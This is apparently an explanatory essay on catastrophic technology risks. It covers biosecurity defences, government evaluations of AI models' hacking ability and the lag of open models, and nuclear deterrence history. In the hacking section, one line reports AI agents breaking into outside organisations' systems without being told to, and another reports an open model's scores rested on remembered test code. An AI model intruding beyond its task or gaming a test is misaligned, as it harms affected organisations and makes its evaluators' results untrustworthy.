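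The agreement is untested because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium. If making one becomes much easier, a consensus among specialists will not stop a hostile person who can do it without their help. The consensus does give governments time to make rules before anyone has invested heavily. In July 2026 the United States adopted a broader policy on dangerous biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

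### Differential development and defensive acceleration

Differential technological development means holding back dangerous technologies, such as mirror bacteria, and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom argues that this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order still matters. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and to put more effort into monitoring outbreaks.

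Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed a related programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Buterin fears that Bostrom's remedies of stronger policing and global governance could concentrate power. He would rather build tools that make defence easier for everyone, so that nobody has to decide who can be trusted with dangerous knowledge.

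Infectious disease is a good test of putting defence first because some defences work against pathogens that nobody has identified. An air filter, for example, removes unfamiliar viruses as effectively as familiar ones. It is unclear whether such defences can be made to work well enough, at a price people will pay, before they are needed.

**Early detection.** Laboratories can monitor a whole city for pathogens by testing its sewage, without anyone having to visit a doctor. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when it has reached 0.1 per cent of a city rather than 1 per cent gains about ten days. In 2024 the American wastewater system had sites serving about 40 per cent of the population, but they tested mainly for diseases already on its list. Detecting a new pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and which few places do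 routinely. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on early detection and faster vaccines. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing, model credits and technical support, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

**Protective equipment.** A disposable N95 mask blocks at least 95 per cent of test particles and costs about a dollar. A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $30 and can last for years with new filters. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, far less than a pandemic would cost. Masks leak if they fit badly, so American workplace rules assume that an ordinary half-face respirator reduces the wearer's exposure only tenfold. Supply has been a bigger problem than performance. Early in 2020, officials said the United States had about 1 per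 cent of the 3.5 billion N95 masks it might need in a severe pandemic.

**Air disinfection.** Good portable filters cost a few hundred dollars. A filter that raises a room's supply of clean air from one air change an hour to six cuts the steady level of airborne virus by about five-sixths. Far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills microbes but hardly penetrates the skin, could do much better. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five of them in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. The lamps reduced airborne bacteria as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have, to 1.6 per cent (3/187) of the level without them.

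Results in ordinary buildings may be weaker, because people also infect one another at close range and in rooms without lamps. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at best a modest fall in respiratory infections. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe, so rooms still need ventilation. The lamps commonly cost hundreds of dollars or more each, and very few buildings have them.

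**Fast vaccines.** Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days. A modelling study by Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines on that schedule would have prevented about 8.3 million Covid deaths. Vaccines also have to reach people, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In August 2025 the American health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to design.

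These defences are much more effective together. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the number doubles every four days. If nothing slowed it, the number would double 25 times in 100 days and reach more than three billion. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would be too late for most people. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the number would double only five times before the vaccine arrived, reaching 3,200.

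### Who pays for defence, and whom it helps

The example works only if the masks and filters are already in place. Buterin's programme is most convincing about what engineers could build, but most of the equipment needed here already exists. The United States ran short of masks because it had not bought and stored enough of a familiar product. An attacker needs to find only one unprotected population, whereas defenders must equip and maintain millions of buildings, perhaps for decades without an attack.

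Markets alone will not do enough of this. A café owner who installs filters pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Nielsen argues that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, and he favours new financial instruments that would reward people for supplying public goods. Both ideas are difficult to apply because nobody knows the value of preventing an attack that may never come. Clean air is a simpler case because it also reduces ordinary illness, so a government could justify at least part of the cost by the sick days it would save.

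Defensive research can also help attackers. The horsepox team's sponsor wanted a new smallpox vaccine, but the project also showed that someone could rebuild a poxvirus. Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, worked on anthrax vaccines and might never have had access to anthrax without that research. The letters infected 22 people, killing five, and cleaning the contaminated postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

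Some defences are much more dangerous to develop than others. To make a vaccine against a future threat, scientists may have to study or even create dangerous viruses. Research on better masks and air filters gives attackers almost no useful information, and these defences work without anyone having to predict the pathogen. An attacker may be able to design a virus that escapes a particular vaccine, but would find it much harder to design one that passes through a good filter and still infects people.

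## AI-assisted hacking as a capability that spreads within months

The speed at which a dangerous skill spreads is easier to measure in hacking than in biology, because researchers can give an AI model a simulated network to attack, record how far it gets and repeat the test with each new model. The results for 2026 show a harmful capability appearing in a few companies' models and then, some months later, in models anyone can download.

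Hacking usually does far less harm than a pandemic, but real attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into outside organisations' systems without being told to.

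### From a weak network to a hardened one

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. On separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

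The Last Ones was an easy target because its builders had planted a route through it and nobody was defending it. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. A newer version of Mythos also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

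AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least 74 per cent under the same conditions. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

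The cost also fell quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team responded to the attack, and some standard protections were missing. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most real companies rely on cloud services, which the test left out. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or human help could improve them. That fairly describes the models' skill, but the results provide little evidence of how often they would get past an alert security team.

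Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine).

### How far open models trail

The models that solved these tests are closed, meaning people can use them only through their developers, who can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can then download the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

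In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

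The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. It was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. But at advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model may be able to afford many more attempts.

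Later estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2026, Haigh cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027.

The size of the gap depends on what is measured, however. NIST found that Kimi K3, another open model, scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of result in 41 samples, while the best models averaged 20. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once.

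Models' familiarity with the test material may inflate such results. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed in a separate test of finding flaws. A model that recognises a program from its training may be much worse at finding flaws in an unfamiliar one. Closed models have the same advantage, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

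AISI warned in July that its estimate could not show whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. At a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model should have matched that jump between August and November, but none of these results clearly shows that one did.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

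The buffer is temporary because an AI capability becomes cheaper to copy once someone has achieved it. Although the best models cost more to train each year, the cost of reaching any fixed level of skill falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments could start by guarding a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

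Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models. Forecasters can also lengthen it by predicting new capabilities, so that defenders start preparing sooner. Forecasting does not seem to have helped much with Zero Energy, since AISI admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it. Defenders therefore had little time to prepare beyond the lag itself.

Developers can use that time for a staged release, giving a powerful model first to people who protect widely used software or essential services. Those people look for flaws and repair them before the model, or an equally capable one, reaches everybody else. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes similar searches by British government teams, who used advanced models in weekly sessions to look for flaws in their own public code so they could repair them before attackers found them.

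Even with better tools, people still have to repair or replace vulnerable systems, which takes time. If a hospital needs a year to replace an old system and the buffer lasts five months, attackers have seven months to use the new capability against the hospital. Toner's suggestions therefore include training the operators of essential services and planning how to recover from large attacks, as well as building better defensive software.

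### What happens when both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), greater investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

When two armies are small, the one defending a long border has to leave gaps, and the attacker can concentrate its forces at one of them. If both armies grow, the attacker can send more troops through a gap, but eventually the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

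Flaws in software behave similarly. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find and fix D, with each side searching independently. The expected number that only the attackers find is

A × (N − D)/N

If each side finds each flaw with the same probability p, this becomes Np(1 − p), because attackers must find the flaw and defenders must miss it. With 100 flaws, the exploitable number is 9 when p is 0.1. It rises to 25 when p is 0.5, then falls to about 1 when p is 0.99. Early improvements in search help attackers because the two sides usually find different flaws. Later improvements help defenders because they leave few flaws that defenders have missed.

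An average of one remaining flaw may still be too many. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 is exploitable at p = 0.99 is about 63 per cent. Other protections may stop an attack that uses a remaining flaw, but they can fail, so organisations also need to detect intruders and keep backups.

The theoretical case for staged release is that a head start for defenders leaves fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers have an open model that finds half of them. If defenders use a newer model that finds 90 per cent, an average of five flaws remain exploitable, compared with 25 if defenders also find only half.

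The model leaves out several things that could change the result. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But programmers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

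### The cost of installing fixes slowly

A fix protects users only once they install it. If users install only 60 per cent of fixes, the number of exploitable flaws out of 100 is 100p(1 − 0.6p).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Exploitable if users install every fix | Exploitable if users install 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 40 |

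The later advantage for defenders almost disappears. At p = 0.99 they have found nearly every flaw, but about 40 stay open because the fixes are not in use. Even the head start from staged release helps much less. When attackers find half the flaws and defenders find 90 per cent, attackers now have 23 to exploit instead of five.

Organisations differ widely from the average. If 60 per cent of them install every fix and the rest install none, each organisation in the first group has about one exploitable flaw and each in the second has 99. Better AI tools would then make careful organisations safer and careless ones more vulnerable. Haigh's warning about British networks is consistent with this, because he based it on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

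A published fix can also help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the delay between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. This makes slow updates much more dangerous. Suppose attackers can find 10 per cent of flaws unaided, while defenders find 99 per cent and users install 60 per cent of the fixes. Attackers could then exploit about four of every 100 flaws. If every published fix revealed the flaw behind it, they could exploit about 40.

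The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take a system off the internet if they cannot update or monitor it. This advice is hard to follow for a factory or hospital whose machines must run all day and may depend on old software. Haigh acknowledges that the measures are familiar and only the urgency is new.

### Why bodies and cities are harder to protect

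Software is unusually favourable to defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, a fix removes a flaw for good, and a company can send that fix to millions of machines at almost no extra cost. Even after a successful attack, an organisation with good backups can often restore what it has lost.

Vaccines and air filters, by contrast, have to reach each person or building separately, and each one costs money. Defenders also have no fixed list of possible pathogens to work through, and they can't reverse deaths the way they can restore lost data from a backup.

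Cities are even harder to defend against nuclear weapons. In the software model, defenders win whenever both sides find the same flaw. Missile defence lacks this advantage, because an interceptor can reach an incoming warhead and still fail to hit it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think their pattern is unlikely to hold for missile defence, although it may hold for defence against drone swarms.

AISI measured the lag only for hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, but Toner's point about falling costs is more general. If an AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus, open models with the same ability might follow within months, while vaccines and clean air could take years to reach everyone. A lag long enough to repair most software could be far too short to protect people from such a virus.

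### Measuring whether a society is ready

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Holding capability and spread fixed matters because successful attacks could become more frequent when attackers have better tools, even if defences have also improved.

Suppose attackers try to disable hospitals 1,000 times a year, succeed in 10 per cent of attempts and close a hospital for ten days with each success. Hospitals lose a total of 1,000 days a year. If better security halves the success rate and better backups cut each closure to two days, the total falls to 100 days. If the number of attempts then triples, it rises to 300 days. The hospitals would suffer more successful attacks than before, 150 instead of 100, but much less harm.

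Tests such as Zero Energy provide only part of what this calculation needs. They measure what a model can do to a particular network that nobody is defending, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Irregular's tests have a similar limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the average success rate on Irregular's simulated attacks rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but it does not show how many organisations could withstand attacks made with the model.

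*When AI Leaves the Lab* similarly argues that, in defence, a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily find and fix real flaws. Better measures of resilience would include the share of essential services that install an urgent fix within a day, and how long they take to restore service in an unannounced exercise. Governments could compare those times with the latest estimate of the lag. These figures would show whether anyone is using the buffer to strengthen defences, but they would be harder to collect than test scores because organisations have reasons to hide their weaknesses.

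### Restricting open models or adapting to them

Some people would rather stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep AI that could enable catastrophic attacks away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, preventing the theft of models and building in safeguards against misuse. The best argument for restriction is that a government can delay a harmless model and allow it later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been published and people have copied it.

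Toner agrees about the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would fail. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, enforcement would have to cover more people and machines, and would restrict freedom more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were extremely costly, even though there was a scarce material to guard. Running a downloaded model requires no comparable material, although the largest models still need expensive hardware.

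Restricting open models would also hurt people with no interest in hacking. With an open model, a hospital or company can keep its data on its own machines and adapt the model to its needs, and safety researchers can study the model's inner workings. A ban in one country might not keep the models out. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from Chinese companies, so an American or British rule would need China's cooperation, which rivalry makes difficult.

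The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Toner supports short delays that give defenders time, and finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders improve their security. If 10 per cent of the remaining vulnerable organisations did so each month, giving them ten months instead of five would cut the share still vulnerable from 59 per cent to 35. If only 2 per cent did so each month, the share would fall from 90 per cent to 82.

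Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together. Adaptation is still the more promising approach to hacking, because most of the necessary measures already exist and delay alone will not get them installed. The case for restriction is stronger when a model could help someone make a contagious pathogen, because defending against one would take much longer.

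## Nuclear weapons among rival states since 1945

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than hacking skills. Only nine states have them 81 years after Hiroshima, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. The danger comes mainly from the reasons those few states might have to attack one another, which makes nuclear rivalry the closest real case to a Type-2a vulnerability. At the peak in 1986 the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilisation, even without the effect of smoke on harvests.

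Between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had the bomb, its leaders considered placing the technology under international control. Some people wanted to use the monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb, by war if necessary. Neither happened, and the two countries ended up deterring each other.

### The plan for international control

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a nuclear arms race. In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how to prevent one. The committee turned to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

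Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that inspection and policing alone would probably fail. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all fissile material and release small amounts for peaceful use. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants among several countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

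According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added swift penalties for violators and denied the great powers a veto over them. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his version, the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

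Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before negotiating controls. He also proposed keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb. Sharing knowledge carried a similar risk. Oppenheimer and his co-authors conceded that sharing even theoretical knowledge could speed up a rival's work on a bomb, but no international authority could operate without it.

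Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The American and Soviet governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope of an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the result. But a softer line on the veto would probably not have been enough, because the bombing of Hiroshima had led Stalin to accelerate his own bomb project, and he had little reason to stop while the Americans were ahead.

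### What Russell and von Neumann said about preventive war

Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Western powers to form the core of a world government, press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and threaten war if it refused. He is reputed to have wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had no bomb, but his support for war was mostly conditional on that refusal. He expected Stalin to give way. But in a private letter of May 1948, he accepted that a war might ruin Western Europe and still thought it would be worth fighting.

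That November, newspapers reported that Russell had urged war in a speech at Westminster School. He replied in *The Times* that he had urged readiness to use force, not an immediate attack. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had favoured the threat. He added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. That was the problem with his position, which still meant planning for war if the other side refused.

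Von Neumann was blunter. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him as saying in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark is second-hand, and it dates from after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly in August 1949. A letter he wrote in 1951 is better evidence of his views. In it he called total war between the United States and the Soviet Union very probable, and concluded that the United States should arm as fast as it could.

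The argument for preventive war depends on that forecast. Suppose that an early war would kill 20 million people and a later one, with both sides armed, 500 million. Attacking early would then save lives on average if the chance of the later war were above 4 per cent. But this assumes that one attack would prevent the later war for good. To ensure that, the victor would have had to occupy the Soviet Union indefinitely, and then every other country that tried to build a bomb.

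An early victory was not assured either. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy completed in April 1950, stated that a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender or keep its army from overrunning most of Europe and Asia. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

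### When it pays to strike first

The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that armed forces would now exist mainly to avert wars, not to win them. A country would be safe if any attacker expected unbearable retaliation. Rivals could deter each other without trusting each other or accepting a common authority, which helps explain why deterrence outlasted the Baruch Plan. Some strategists now want to apply deterrence to the race for advanced AI.

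Deterrence fails if a first strike can disarm the other side. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if the enemy struck first, but only 10 if it struck first itself, because the enemy would have little left to retaliate with. If p is the probability that the enemy will attack, the expected damage from waiting is 100p, so striking first is less damaging than waiting once p exceeds 10 per cent. If enough enemy weapons would survive to raise the damage from striking first to 95 units, p would have to exceed 95 per cent.

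A low threshold for striking first is dangerous because each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. Suppose each government sees a 4 per cent chance that its rival will attack whatever happens. Neither knows how likely an attack must seem before the other would strike first, and each thinks any threshold from 0 to 40 per cent equally likely. A rival with a threshold below 4 per cent will strike out of fear alone. That adds a tenth of the remaining 96 per cent, so the chance of attack rises from 4 to 13.6 per cent. Both governments can work this out, and now a rival with any threshold below 13.6 per cent would strike. Repeating the calculation gives 37 per cent, then 92, then certainty.

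The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If secure retaliation instead puts the loss from striking between 75 and 115, a 4 per cent fear of attack gives nobody a reason to strike, and the fear stays at 4 per cent.

Real leaders have been more cautious than these figures suggest. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach America, White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a first strike against them. He found that it might well succeed, but that millions of Americans could die if even a few Soviet weapons survived. President Kennedy did not order the strike. Even a small and vulnerable force can deter an opponent who is unsure of destroying all of it.

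### Weapons that survive an attack

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Bostrom reports that strategists commonly believe both superpowers had this ability by the mid-1960s, and that American war plans leaned much more towards pre-emption before then.

The United States first tried keeping bombers in the air around the clock. This was expensive and made accidents more likely. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the patrols ended soon afterwards.

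Concrete silos protected land-based missiles, but large numbers of these missiles also threatened the other side. If a single warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two independent warheads leave it a 1 per cent chance of surviving, so an attack with two warheads per silo on 1,000 silos leaves about ten missiles. Such an attack took 2,000 missiles when each carried one warhead, but only 200 once engineers had put ten warheads on each. Either of two countries with equal forces could then disarm the other by firing first.

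Submarines avoided this difficulty because an attacker did not know where to aim. The first American missile submarine, which carried 16 missiles, went on patrol in 1960. The Soviet Union added missiles on road-mobile launchers in 1985. Neither kind of weapon had to be fired quickly to escape destruction, so a government that received a warning of attack could wait before responding.

Better tracking of submarines could undermine deterrence. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all eight is 43 per cent. On a scale where peace is a loss of 0 and being attacked first is a loss of 100, suppose the attacker loses 10 if it sinks all eight and 95 if it sinks fewer. Its expected loss from a first strike is then 58, so striking first makes sense only if its chance of being attacked exceeds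 58 per cent. Raising the chance of sinking each submarine to 99 per cent lowers that threshold to about 17 per cent. Deterrence can therefore survive fairly good tracking but weaken rapidly as tracking becomes almost perfect.

Missile defence can have a similar effect. A shield that stops 20 warheads is almost useless against 400, but it can stop all that remain if a first strike has already destroyed 95 per cent of them. Russia and China therefore have reason to see American defences as part of a possible attack, whatever the American government intends. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States withdrew in 2002. Its planned Golden Dome system could cost $1.2 trillion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of its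 yearbook.

Deterrence only partly explains the nuclear peace. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, though neither opponent could have retaliated in kind. Many scholars attribute this restraint to a taboo against any use of the weapons. Others think great powers have had less to fight over because conquest has become less profitable in industrial economies. Bostrom warns that a technology that greatly raised the value of land or raw materials could make conquest more profitable again.

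### Why there are nine nuclear states and not dozens

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. About 30 countries have built, sought or seriously considered them. Only ten are known to have built their own, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

The physical barrier to building a bomb is getting fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. Making that much takes large plants and specialised equipment, so other governments often have time to notice and respond. Governments can also destroy the material. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for roughly 20,000 bombs,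 and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel.

Alliances, diplomatic pressure and military force, as well as the scarcity of fissile material, have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Germany and Japan could have made the material decades ago, but they had American protection, and building a bomb would have put that protection at risk. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up secret programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

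The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members, turned such restraint into a formal rule. It recognises five nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

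How much the treaty itself achieved is hard to tell, since the countries most willing to sign were those that did not want a bomb. It probably helped by reassuring them that their neighbours would not build one either. But it lets members own enrichment plants as long as inspectors can visit them, and leave at three months' notice with everything they have learned. The consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this weakness. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for years while it was a member.

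The treaty's members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, most recently at the one that ended on 22 May 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. In 2022 the obstacle was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. These failures do not change anyone's obligations, but SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees the latest as a blow to the bargain in which the nuclear states disarm and other states forgo nuclear weapons.

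### Three close calls

A government that fears losing its missiles may plan to fire them as soon as its sensors report an attack. This protects the missiles from a surprise attack but makes a false alarm more dangerous.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed the captain. It is undisputed that B-59 carried the torpedo, but other officers from the same flotilla have questioned Orlov's account of the order.

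A 1981 report by Congress's auditors gives a good account of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system, and screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers confirmed that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip generated false counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

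**The Soviet false alarm of 1983.** On 26 September, Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight on high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and commanders might have waited for radar to confirm the report, so it is unclear how close the alarm came to starting a war.

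Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) supports a similar view by showing how safeguards can interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, replied in 2017 that people and procedures stopped every incident, as they were meant to.

The disagreement is largely about how likely each incident was to end in war. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 90 per cent. The documents show which safeguards failed and which worked, but not how likely the ones that worked were to fail.

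### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The 81 years without nuclear war are separate evidence about the risk. If the yearly risk has been a constant r, the chance of going that long without one is about e^(−81r). That chance is 5 per cent when r is about 3.7 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record is compatible with any yearly risk up to that level.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
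|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92% | 10% |
| 1 per cent | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7 per cent | 5% | 98% |

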